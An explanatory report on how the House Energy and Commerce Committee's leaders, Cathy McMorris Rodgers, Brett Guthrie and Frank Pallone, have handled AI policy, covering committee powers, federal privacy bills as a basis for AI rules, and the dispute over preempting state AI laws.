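# House Energy and Commerce Committee leaders on AI: Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone

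## The three leaders and the powers of their posts

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, a standing committee of the US House of Representatives, writes much of the federal legislation on energy, telecommunications, health care and consumer protection, so many bills that affect artificial intelligence pass through it. Three people have led the committee's Republicans and Democrats since 2023. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington state, was chair until January 2025, and Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, followed her. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been the senior Democrat throughout.

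The chair, a member of the majority party, leads the committee and largely decides which hearings and votes it holds. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so Pallone, now ranking member, is in line to become chair in January 2027.

### What the committee covers

The House Energy and Commerce Committee dates from 1795 and describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. (Authorizing committees write the laws that create programs and set agencies' powers, while appropriations committees decide yearly spending.) House Democrats' *Committee on Energy and Commerce* lists telecommunications, consumer protection, food and drug safety, public health, air quality, energy supply and interstate commerce among the committee's subjects, and counts five Cabinet departments and seven independent agencies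 within its jurisdiction. Several of those agencies already deal with AI under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including the misuse of personal data, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software. The committee has 54 members in the 2025–2027 Congress, according to EBSCO, and six subcommittees: health; energy; environment; oversight and investigations; commerce, manufacturing and trade; and communications and technology.

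AI does not fall under any single one of the committee's six subcommittees. In April 2025 Guthrie held a hearing on AI before the full committee. In his prepared remarks, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing on AI*, he acknowledged that a subcommittee would normally have handled such a session, but said the full committee was doing so because AI "touches all jurisdictions". He argued that AI would need enormous amounts of energy, and said he had heard that one Microsoft data center can draw as much power as the city of Seattle. Producing that energy raised questions of environmental protection. The commerce and telecommunications subcommittees would deal with privacy and networks, and AI had particular uses in health care. Guthrie also wanted his colleagues to hear from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive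 of Google, who had presented a book on AI at the Library of Congress. The rest of the hearing was largely about competition with China.

The committee's later work fits his description. In April 2026 the commerce subcommittee held a hearing on semiconductors. In September the environment subcommittee examined a draft bill meant to keep the cost of infrastructure that serves data centers out of household water rates. *Why energy will have a starring role if Democrats take Congress* (Geman, 2026) reported shortly before the election that Alyssa DaCunha, a WilmerHale lawyer who advises clients on congressional investigations, expected the committee to be the "center of gravity" on data centers under a Democratic majority.

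Some large questions about AI fall mainly to other House committees. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright and the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls on advanced chips, so a leader of Energy and Commerce may have little record on either issue even if they care about it.

### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

Pallone and McMorris Rodgers worked together on one bill that became law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. It forbids data brokers to pass Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies that those countries control. Data brokers are companies that gather and sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Axios (2024) singled out the two leaders' work against data brokers when it described Pallone's record on technology.

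Pallone introduced the bill on March 5, 2024, and the House referred it to Energy and Commerce. Most bills get no further. Members introduce thousands in each two-year Congress, and a chair can leave nearly all of them untouched. McMorris Rodgers took this one up two days later, on March 7. The full committee held a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on, and they voted 50–0 to do so.

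The chair makes most of the choices that lead to such a vote. He or she picks the topics of hearings and invites most of the witnesses, though the minority usually gets to invite at least one. The chair also decides which bills go to a markup and leads the negotiations over their text. At a markup on September 2, 2026, Guthrie put ten bills before the committee, six of them on nuclear energy, and the committee sent all ten to the House floor. He argued for one of them, a railway bill, by saying that no single state should dictate policy for the rest of the country. That is an argument for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption is also the central issue in the dispute over state AI laws.

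A new chair also organizes the committee's work. When Pallone took over in 2019, he called a meeting for January 24 to adopt the committee's rules and settle the names, jurisdictions and membership of its subcommittees, according to Next TV's *Pallone Schedules Meeting to Formalize Committee, Subcommittees*. Each House committee must then adopt a plan for overseeing the executive branch. Guthrie's February 2025 plan targeted energy efficiency standards and the Environmental Protection Agency's statutory authority, among other things, according to *Energy and Commerce GOP lays out oversight targets* (Picon, 2025).

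The ranking member has less power than the chair. He speaks right after the chair at hearings and markups, and he can offer amendments, which the majority can vote down. He can also write to companies and agencies. The Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, for example, has publicized his demand that airlines explain their use of surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to help set a customer's price. A company can ignore a letter from the minority at little legal risk, but it has to treat one from the majority more carefully because House committees can issue subpoenas.

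Pallone's main leverage is his ability to withhold cooperation. House leaders usually bring uncontroversial bills to the floor under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the data-broker bill this way on March 20, 2024, by 414–0. If Pallone had turned his party against it, McMorris Rodgers would have needed House leaders to set aside floor time for a contested debate. The bill would then have gone to the Senate with only one party's backing, and most bills there have long needed 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote.

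Even a bill that both committee leaders support can fail. The speaker and the majority leader control the House floor, and their opposition can stop a bill while it is still in committee. In June 2024 McMorris Rodgers cancelled a markup of a privacy bill after Republican leaders objected to it, and Axios reported that Pallone complained about their interference. The Senate can also block a bill. It never passed the data-broker bill on its own, and the measure became law only because House leaders placed it in a package with foreign aid, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which had come out of Guthrie's committee, from a budget bill. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

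### Three careers on the committee

| Leader | Post on the full committee | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy McMorris Rodgers (Republican, Washington) | Ranking member | January 3, 2021 to January 3, 2023 |
| | Chair | January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025 |
| Brett Guthrie (Republican, Kentucky) | Chair | Since January 3, 2025 |
| Frank Pallone (Democrat, New Jersey) | Ranking member | January 3, 2015 to January 3, 2019 |
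| | Chair | January 3, 2019 to January 3, 2023 |
| | Ranking member | Since January 3, 2023 |

McMorris Rodgers entered the House in 2005 and chaired the House Republican Conference, the organization of all House Republicans, from 2013 to 2019. She later became the first woman to chair Energy and Commerce. She did not run again in 2024 and left Congress on January 3, 2025, so her record as a committee leader on AI ends before most of the fight over state AI laws.

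Guthrie, a member of the House since 2009, led the health subcommittee before becoming chair. On December 9, 2024, the Republican steering committee, which proposes committee chairs, chose him over Bob Latta, who chaired the subcommittee on communications and technology. Axios' *Rep. Brett Guthrie wins Energy and Commerce gavel* (2024) reproduced the priorities his office had sent earlier that year. They included beating China to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, speeding up broadband permits and protecting infrastructure from foreign adversaries, but not AI. At the April 2025 hearing, he told Schmidt that the book had given him "a sense of mission" for his time as chair. His interest in AI therefore seems more recent than his concern with China.

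Pallone has sat in the House since 1988. He won the committee's top Democratic post after the 2014 elections, beating Anna Eshoo of California by 100 votes to 90 even though the party's leader, Nancy Pelosi, supported her. *Pallone chosen for another term as top Energy & Commerce Democrat* (Fox, 2024) reports that he has faced no serious challenge for the post since. This was true even in December 2024, when House Democrats were replacing the senior members of at least three other committees. He has dealt with AI both in the majority, when he wrote privacy legislation as chair, and in the minority since 2023, where he has had to bargain with Republicans or oppose them.

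### The 2026 election and the next chair

Democrats won the House on November 3, 2026, and ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate* (2026) projected that they would also win the Senate. A week later, the law firm K&L Gates, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), put the new majorities at 250 or more seats in the House and 54 or more in the Senate. House committees usually reflect the party split of the full House, so the next Democratic chair can expect a comfortable margin on Energy and Commerce. Republicans have held 30 of the committee's 54 seats since 2025.

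Pallone does not yet have the post. House Democrats choose their committee leaders by a vote of their full caucus, and no vote on Energy and Commerce had been reported by December 5, 2026. The party was still organizing. Hakeem Jeffries, its nominee for speaker, had named the three heads of its Steering and Policy Committee, which helps fill committee posts, only on December 2, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz. One of those heads, Nanette Barragán, sits on Energy and Commerce.

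The delay means little by itself, since the caucus chose Pallone unanimously on December 3 in 2020 and on December 11 in 2024. Keith (2026) reported on November 23, in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, that Democrats on the committee are preparing to take control. Pallone is the obvious choice for chair by seniority and past practice, but he is only in line for the post until the caucus votes.

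Even as chair, Pallone would gain more power over the agenda than over the law. President Trump could still veto bills, and the Democratic majorities are well short of the 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate needed to override him if every member votes. Geman expected some, though limited, room for legislation beyond "messaging bills", which a party puts forward mainly to show where it stands. A chair can start holding hearings, requesting documents and issuing subpoenas in January without the president's signature.

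### Statements, votes and bills as evidence

The record of the three leaders includes several kinds of material, which do not all carry the same weight. Prepared statements are the most plentiful. Staff usually help write them and the committee's press office publishes them, so they are good evidence of what a leader wants the public to hear, but they commit the leader to little. In April 2025, for example, Guthrie said he wanted a regulatory framework for AI that most members of both parties could support, a description that many different bills would fit.

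A vote records a member's position on a particular text, but that text may cover many subjects. The House's 414–0 vote in March 2024 shows what members thought about data brokers. Its vote on the foreign aid package a month later shows much less about that subject, because members were also deciding on TikTok's ownership and sanctions. Committee votes on single amendments are often more revealing than votes on final passage of a large bill.

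Sponsorship is a stronger sign, since a sponsor endorses specific duties and penalties. It is strongest from a chair, who can move the bill and will have to defend it against the industries it affects. A ranking member can sponsor an ambitious bill knowing that the majority will never bring it up, so Pallone's bills from his years in the minority are an uncertain guide to what he would push through in 2027. Joint statements by a party's members are harder to interpret because they record a position that everyone could sign, and the leader may have wanted more or less.

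Bills by other members of the committee are the easiest to mistake for the leaders' own positions. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft drew wide attention as a possible basis for federal law. Both sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*. The draft is evidence of what some members of both parties could accept. Attributing its terms to Guthrie or Pallone would require some action by that leader, such as a markup listing, a vote or a signature.

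## Privacy law as the first step in regulating AI

In 2023 Congress held several hearings on generative AI, which produces text and images. Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone disagreed about much of the subject, but both wanted Congress to start with a general privacy law. Developers build AI systems from huge amounts of data, much of it about people. The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records and information about children under 13, but no general law that limits what companies may collect. A company can therefore gather personal data for one purpose and later train an AI system on it. They argued that rules for finished AI systems would not prevent this, so Congress should regulate the data first.

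The factual claims in this argument are hard to dispute, but they do not alone show that privacy law should come first, since Congress could write rules for data and for AI systems at the same time.

### Where McMorris Rodgers and Pallone differed

McMorris Rodgers made her case in September 2023, a week after Senator Chuck Schumer brought technology executives to Washington to discuss AI. In taped remarks to a privacy conference, she worried that lawmakers would lose sight of data protection. "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation," she said, according to The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the ‘foundation for any AI efforts’*. Twelve states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by then, and the Federal Trade Commission was working on privacy rules that she described as "yet another layer". She wanted one national standard instead, arguing that the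 differences among state laws raised compliance costs, hurt small businesses and protected some Americans better than others.

Pallone told the full committee on December 13, 2023, that "the bedrock of any AI regulation must be privacy legislation," according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said such legislation had to include data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. It also had to include algorithmic accountability, meaning duties to assess automated systems for harms such as discrimination and to answer for them.

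Pallone also called "notice and consent" "wholly insufficient". Under that approach, a company describes its practices in a privacy policy and treats the user's agreement as permission. Under data minimization, the law limits what the company may do with the data, so less depends on whether users read the policy.

Pallone and McMorris Rodgers both supported a national privacy standard and data minimization. Her spokesman, Sean Kelly, said she wanted to stop large technology companies from "collecting your data without limit" to feed their algorithms, according to *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation*, a Roll Call article republished by the Heinrich Böll Foundation. But she argued that privacy law must come before AI law. Pallone focused mainly on what legislation should contain, and his position leaves room for Congress to pass both together.

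### The hearings of autumn 2023

The committee held most of its AI hearings that autumn in subcommittees, beginning on October 18 with the one then responsible for data and commerce. "Data is the lifeblood of artificial intelligence," McMorris Rodgers said there, according to the law blog Privacy World. Members and witnesses from both sides wanted to build on the committee's 2022 privacy bill, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023). They also discussed larger FTC fines, mandatory impact assessments and watermarks for AI-generated content.

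At an October 19 hearing on energy, Pallone repeated his "bedrock" line. On November 14 the communications subcommittee took up AI in telecommunications networks. FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023) reported that McMorris Rodgers used that session to criticize President Biden's executive order on AI but agreed with him that a privacy law should come first. A week later she and Guthrie announced a hearing on AI in health care. In their joint statement (Vote Smart, *Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI*, 2023), they objected to AI developers using identifiable personal data without consent and listed a national privacy standard among the possible safeguards.

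The full committee held its first hearing on AI on December 13. Officials from the departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services testified about their agencies' work. McMorris Rodgers said the earlier sessions had confirmed that a national privacy standard was "foundational" to American leadership in AI. Axios noted that she and Pallone had still not reintroduced their 2022 bill. Pallone listed harms that people had already reported, including scams with cloned voices, chatbots that leaked medical records and hiring systems that discriminated against women.

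Groups with opposing interests also supported the privacy-first position, though they disagreed widely about what the law should do. *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023), a letter from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, described privacy legislation as a "foundational pillar" of AI governance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which represents businesses, asked for a single national standard that would fully preempt state privacy laws.

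### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

The committee had come closest to settling that disagreement in July 2022, when it approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Pallone was then chair and McMorris Rodgers was ranking member.

The bill would have let companies collect and use personal data only when necessary and proportionate to provide something the person had requested, or to serve a purpose on a fixed list, such as preventing fraud. It would also have prohibited uses of data that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability. Large companies would have had to assess their riskier algorithms every year and send the results to the FTC.

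The bill would have overridden state privacy laws on matters it covered, but it exempted a list of state laws, including civil rights laws and Illinois's law on biometric data. It also contained a private right of action, which would have let people sue companies for breaking the law without waiting for a government agency to act, starting two years after the law took effect.

The full House never voted on the bill. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker, opposed it because she thought it would protect Californians less than their state's law did. In March 2023, after Republicans had taken the House, McMorris Rodgers warned at a hearing that parts of the bill could reward lawyers who wanted strict rules so that they could sue more businesses, The Record reported.

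### The American Privacy Rights Act and the cancelled markup

McMorris Rodgers nevertheless accepted private lawsuits in her next attempt. In April 2024 she and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. The Congressional Research Service (2024) found that the draft borrowed heavily from the 2022 bill but allowed private lawsuits immediately. The draft also added a right to opt out of certain algorithmic decisions.

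The Washington think tank CSIS explains the draft's main terms in *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*. Companies could process personal data only to provide a requested service or for one of 15 permitted purposes. Large companies had to test risky algorithms for unequal effects on protected groups. The draft overrode conflicting state privacy laws but not state laws on subjects such as civil rights. A company facing a private lawsuit would first have had 30 days to correct the violation. The law firm White & Case's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act seeks to establish a comprehensive national framework* says the opt-out covered decisions about housing, employment, education, health care, insurance, credit and access to public places.

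The bill no longer had the algorithm provisions when McMorris Rodgers introduced it on June 25, 2024, with Pallone as a cosponsor. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) has sections on data minimization, data brokers and "enforcement by persons", but none on civil rights or algorithms. It therefore lacked one of the two things Pallone had said AI regulation must rest on. Another section would end the FTC's own privacy rulemaking, which McMorris Rodgers had complained about in 2023.

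According to the encyclopedia article *American Privacy Rights Act*, the removal was a concession to Republicans, while Democrats got narrower preemption of state laws. But Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, objected to private lawsuits, which the new text still allowed. Republican leaders then signaled that they would not let the bill advance whatever the committee decided, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup on June 27, the day it was due.

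Pallone called the leaders' interference "outrageous" and praised McMorris Rodgers for her "dedication to giving Americans back control of their data", according to *House energy commerce committee cancels apra privacy bill markup*, a news report reposted on techyes.pages.dev. He said he would keep working with her. She had argued for a privacy law since before the AI hearings, but none had passed when she left Congress six months later.

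### Guthrie's working group and the SECURE Data Act

Guthrie began again in February 2025 with an all-Republican privacy working group led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The two later said they had wanted "to reset the discussion" (Rep. Fedorchak's office, *Fedorchak, Colleagues Unveil National Data Privacy Legislative Framework*). The group spent 15 months on its work and reviewed more than 250 written responses. Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act, on April 21, 2026.

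Guthrie resisted comparisons with the earlier bills. He told reporters that McMorris Rodgers had needed the agreement of a Democratic Senate and president, as quoted by Mollenkamp in *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard*. His own model was Kentucky's privacy law, which a Republican legislature had passed and a Democratic governor had signed. At the subcommittee hearing on June 3, he gave another reason for a lighter law, saying, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*).

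The bill differs most from its predecessors in its version of data minimization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) would require companies to collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they choose and disclose to consumers. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, such as health diagnoses and precise location, and to use any data for a new purpose incompatible with the disclosed ones. Consumers could also see, correct and delete their data and refuse its sale.

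| Text | Data minimization | Algorithms | State laws | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Data needed for a requested service or a listed purpose | Ban on discriminatory uses; yearly assessments by large companies | Displaces laws on matters it covers, with exceptions | Yes, after two years |
| American Privacy Rights Act, April 2024 draft | Much the same | Ban on discriminatory uses; assessments; opt-out from important decisions | Much the same | Yes, at once |
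| American Privacy Rights Act, June 2024 bill | Much the same | No section | Displaces somewhat fewer laws than the April draft | Yes |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Data needed for any purpose the company discloses | Opt-out from some fully automated denials | Displaces any law that "relates to" the bill | No |

Pallone told the June hearing that this was "notice-and-consent by a different name", according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026). He said companies could use data however they chose if they disclosed the use in the fine print. That is slightly overstated, given the consent rules, but largely right for ordinary data, because a company that wants to do more can disclose more.

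He also attacked the preemption clause, saying it would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data, stop Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step, and override state laws on wiretapping and robocalls. Courts would decide how far the clause reached, but its wording supports his concern. In a 1993 railway case, *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood*, the Supreme Court treated "covering" as a narrower term than "relating to" in a preemption clause. The earlier privacy bills took the narrower approach.

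Supporters reply that the bill follows existing state laws. ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, a commentary from a technology policy think tank, argues that the bill's data minimization rule mirrors the language of most state privacy laws and that few of those laws allow private lawsuits. Jay Obernolte, a member of the working group, noted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law* that most states have no such law. The bill would benefit residents of those states but hurt residents of the states with the strictest laws.

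Some Republicans had doubts too. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get clear permission before sharing anyone's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often clicks "yes" without reading, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Bentz's experience illustrates Pallone's objection to notice and consent.

The bill has not advanced since that hearing. Guthrie left it off the list for the July 20 markup, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026). At the end of August, LegiScan, a bill-tracking site, still listed it as pending in committee in *US HB8413* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. At the hearing, Pallone said he still thought a compromise like the earlier ones was possible.

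### What the bills would reach

The privacy-first argument rests on the assumption that a privacy law would govern much of what worries people about AI. Three examples suggest how much of that these bills would cover.

The 2022, 2024 and 2026 bills all exclude publicly available information, so they would not cover public web posts that a company uses to train a chatbot. Under the SECURE Data Act, this information includes anything that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. The bill would therefore still cover a post shared only with friends. The exclusion is a serious gap because developers train generative models on vast amounts of text and images from the internet.

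The bills matter more for private data, such as a person's conversations with a chatbot. Even there, the SECURE Data Act does not restrict collecting or using personal data for internal research to develop or improve a product. A developer could plausibly describe training a new model as such research. The 2024 draft had a similar weakness, since its permitted purposes included product development. CSIS warned that the draft's effect would depend on how companies and courts interpreted those purposes.

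Federal civil rights law already forbids hiring tools that discriminate against women, but an applicant who is rejected automatically has little chance of discovering why. Algorithmic accountability could help. The 2022 bill and the April 2024 draft would have required large companies to assess their algorithms for such effects, and the draft would also have let people opt out. Both excluded employee information, which left some doubt about whether they covered tools that an employer uses on its own applicants. The June 2024 bill dropped the assessments and the opt-out.

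The SECURE Data Act would do very little in this case. It forbids companies to process data in violation of existing federal discrimination law, but the FTC could not enforce that clause and would have to pass complaints to other agencies. The bill lets people opt out of profiling that a company uses to deny them health care, rental housing or a job, but only if no human has any involvement in the decision. A recruiter's brief review of the result could be enough to avoid the requirement. Other clauses exempt data that companies process for job applications and exclude people acting in an "employment context" from the definition of a consumer. ITIF presents the opt-out as a protection in lending and employment, but the bill's list of decisions omits lending, and these exemptions may cancel much of the protection for job applicants.

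A criminal might use an AI model to break into a retailer's network. All three bills would require the retailer to take reasonable care of its customers' data, and a breach would expose less if the retailer held less data. None of the bills would require the AI developer to test whether its model can assist an attack, or to limit that ability. In December 2023, Pallone called for something broader, saying developers must run "every test they can" before they deploy a model. A law requiring such tests for cyberattacks would be an AI law, and it would not depend on a privacy law.

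### Whether privacy-first delays AI rules

The obvious objection to "privacy first" is that it could postpone AI law indefinitely, because privacy is one of the most stubborn disputes in technology policy. The committee's leaders have now backed general privacy bills in three successive Congresses, and none has reached a full House vote. Rules on cyberattacks, for example, would gain almost nothing from the delay.

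Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Mollenkamp that a privacy law could already handle some of the problems that people want AI rules to solve, and that Congress probably has to deal with conflicting state privacy laws before conflicting state AI laws. His argument has some merit. Fights over preemption and private lawsuits have held up every privacy bill, and they would come up again in a broad AI bill, so a settlement on privacy could serve as a model.

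But the reply is a better argument for passing a privacy law than for passing it first. Congress could equally reach its settlement on a narrow AI bill and then apply it to privacy. It is also hard to show that the privacy-first position has blocked an AI law, because no broad AI bill has had enough support to pass. The objection applies most to McMorris Rodgers, who wanted Congress to finish with privacy before "any AI legislation". It applies less to Pallone, who asked for privacy protections as the basis of AI regulation without saying that everything else should wait. Guthrie has not followed this order in practice, since his committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, while the country still had no general privacy law.

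## American AI leadership and the override of state AI laws

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone have all said that the United States should lead the world in AI, but they disagree about what threatens that lead. McMorris Rodgers wanted a national privacy standard and feared European-style regulation. Guthrie describes a contest with China that one side will win. Pallone also talks of a race, but he worries more about chips, electricity and trade, and he wants protections for consumers. The disagreement matters in practice because Republicans now use American leadership as a main argument for preempting state AI laws.

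### The dispute over Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. At the full committee's hearing on December 13, McMorris Rodgers warned that it leaned toward European overregulation. Pallone welcomed the order at the same hearing, saying it recognized "both the promise and peril of AI", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials* (2023). He singled out its instructions to federal departments, such as those for the health department to collect and act on reports of harm from AI in health care and for the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarking AI-generated content.

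The comparison with Europe overstated what the order did. Five days before the hearing, European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, a law that bans some uses of AI and backs its other rules with large fines. Biden's order mostly told federal agencies what to do. Its main requirement for private companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. McMorris Rodgers had more reason to worry about what might follow, since agencies could later have turned guidance into binding rules. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before it was clear whether they would.

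### The April 2025 hearing

Guthrie gave his fullest account of American AI leadership at the hearing with Eric Schmidt on April 9, 2025. He summed up Schmidt's message as "the U.S. versus China" and compared the stakes to the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). People in the industry had told him that the country already had the brainpower and the capital. He said it needed energy and "the correct regulatory framework".

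He used Europe as a cautionary example, saying that its economy had been about as large as America's in 2008 and that the American economy was now about 80 percent larger. He blamed Europe's energy policy and regulation. The figure is roughly right for the euro area at market exchange rates, but it is poor evidence about the effect of AI rules. The euro lost about a quarter of its value against the dollar over that period, which makes Europe's economy look smaller in dollars. Most of the gap also opened before the AI Act came into force in August 2024.

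Guthrie argued for bipartisan rules by citing investors who had told him they could not plan around rules that changed every two to four years. He did not mention state laws in his opening statement.

Pallone accepted the goal but said Trump was undermining it. Tariffs had raised the price of steel, aluminum and chips, and House Republicans were preparing to repeal energy tax credits that, by his account, supported well over 90 percent of the generating capacity about to join the grid. Trump had also threatened to repeal the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into making semiconductors in the United States. Pallone said Republicans looked as if they were "purposely trying to lose that race to China".

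Pallone's speech was partisan, but much of it applied Guthrie's own standard. Guthrie had just cited Schmidt's view that the country would need every source of energy, which is hard to reconcile with ending support for most of the new supply. Pallone then said that current law did too little to protect people from AI systems that violate their privacy, give them false information or discriminate against them.

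### From leadership to preemption

The argument for preemption starts from the claim that the United States and China are competing over AI and that the result matters greatly. A country can gain from a lead, especially in cyberattack and defense, even if, as some critics object, nobody has defined what winning would mean. Guthrie and Pallone both accept the opening claim, so their dispute is over a later part of the argument.

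The next claim is that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The state laws passed so far for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, give this claim little support. California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires these companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it "light-touch" and notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a bare-bones document. The federal government has intervened far more heavily. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Supporters of preemption can reply that they are worried about future state laws, and Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, does expect states to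 pass more demanding laws over the next few years.

Supporters of preemption must also show that having many different state laws is a problem in itself. In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado 2026) also argues for a federal standard that prevents conflicting state requirements. Frontier developers so far face little conflict, because California, New York and Illinois have substantially identical transparency rules. State rules on automated decisions, such as hiring, differ more. Another complaint, which applies even when state laws agree, is that California is making policy for the whole country if every developer follows its law. Guthrie used that reasoning about railways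 in September 2026.

Even if all of this is true, it is not enough to justify Congress overriding state laws without passing rules of its own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have protected the public while Congress has stalled. The best reply is that the federal government can do things that states cannot. Bullock argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing program for technology companies in other states, while the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and license the auditors. That is a good argument for federal regulation, but it supports preemption only where federal rules serve the same purpose as the state laws they displace.

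### Three ways to write a federal law

Congress could set a federal minimum that states may exceed. It took this approach to medical privacy, where states can protect patients more strictly than federal rules do. A federal minimum would keep state protections in place, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

A federal standard that replaces state rules would solve that problem, but it would also stop states from responding to new harms. The results would then depend largely on how good the federal rules are and how easily Congress can update them.

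A state-law moratorium bars states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress could pass one without setting any federal rules. Congress passed a similar temporary ban on new state taxes on internet access in 1998 and later made it permanent, which is one reason to be cautious about promises that a moratorium will be temporary.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

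Guthrie's committee voted 30–24, along party lines, on May 14, 2025, to approve a moratorium on state AI laws as part of the Republican budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The bill set no federal rules for AI companies to replace those laws.

Under narrow exceptions, states could still enforce laws meant to make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job. The version that passed the House also exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties. A coalition letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), called the scope of the preemption "sweeping".

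Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, without Democratic votes.

One defense of the moratorium, based on Guthrie's remarks in April, is that ten years without new state rules would have given investors the stability they had asked him for. But he had also called for a regulatory framework that both parties could support, and the moratorium was neither a framework nor bipartisan. Pallone had complained in April that protections against harmful AI were too weak, and the moratorium would have suspended some of the few that existed. On May 22 the House passed the whole budget bill 215–214, with Guthrie voting for it and Pallone against. Those votes are weak evidence of their views on the moratorium alone, since the bill also covered taxes and Medicaid.

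In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten it to five years. That compromise collapsed on June 30, and the next day the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, few senators were willing to defend the idea in a recorded vote.

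### The White House framework of March 2026

House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order calling for a national policy on AI. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot displace them by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

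On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a framework for Congress to enact that called for broad preemption of state AI laws and opposed "open-ended liability" for AI companies, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). Guthrie backed it the same day in a joint statement with the speaker, the majority leader and two other committee chairs. They said Congress had to act to "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). They also promised to work "across the aisle" on a law with "important protections for American families", as quoted in MLex's *US House Republicans pledge to pass AI policy framework* (2026).

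The statement committed Guthrie to a national law, which the 2025 moratorium had not included, but not to particular duties for AI companies.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. Two more members of each party joined them. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but this time he accepted substantial federal rules in return for preemption.

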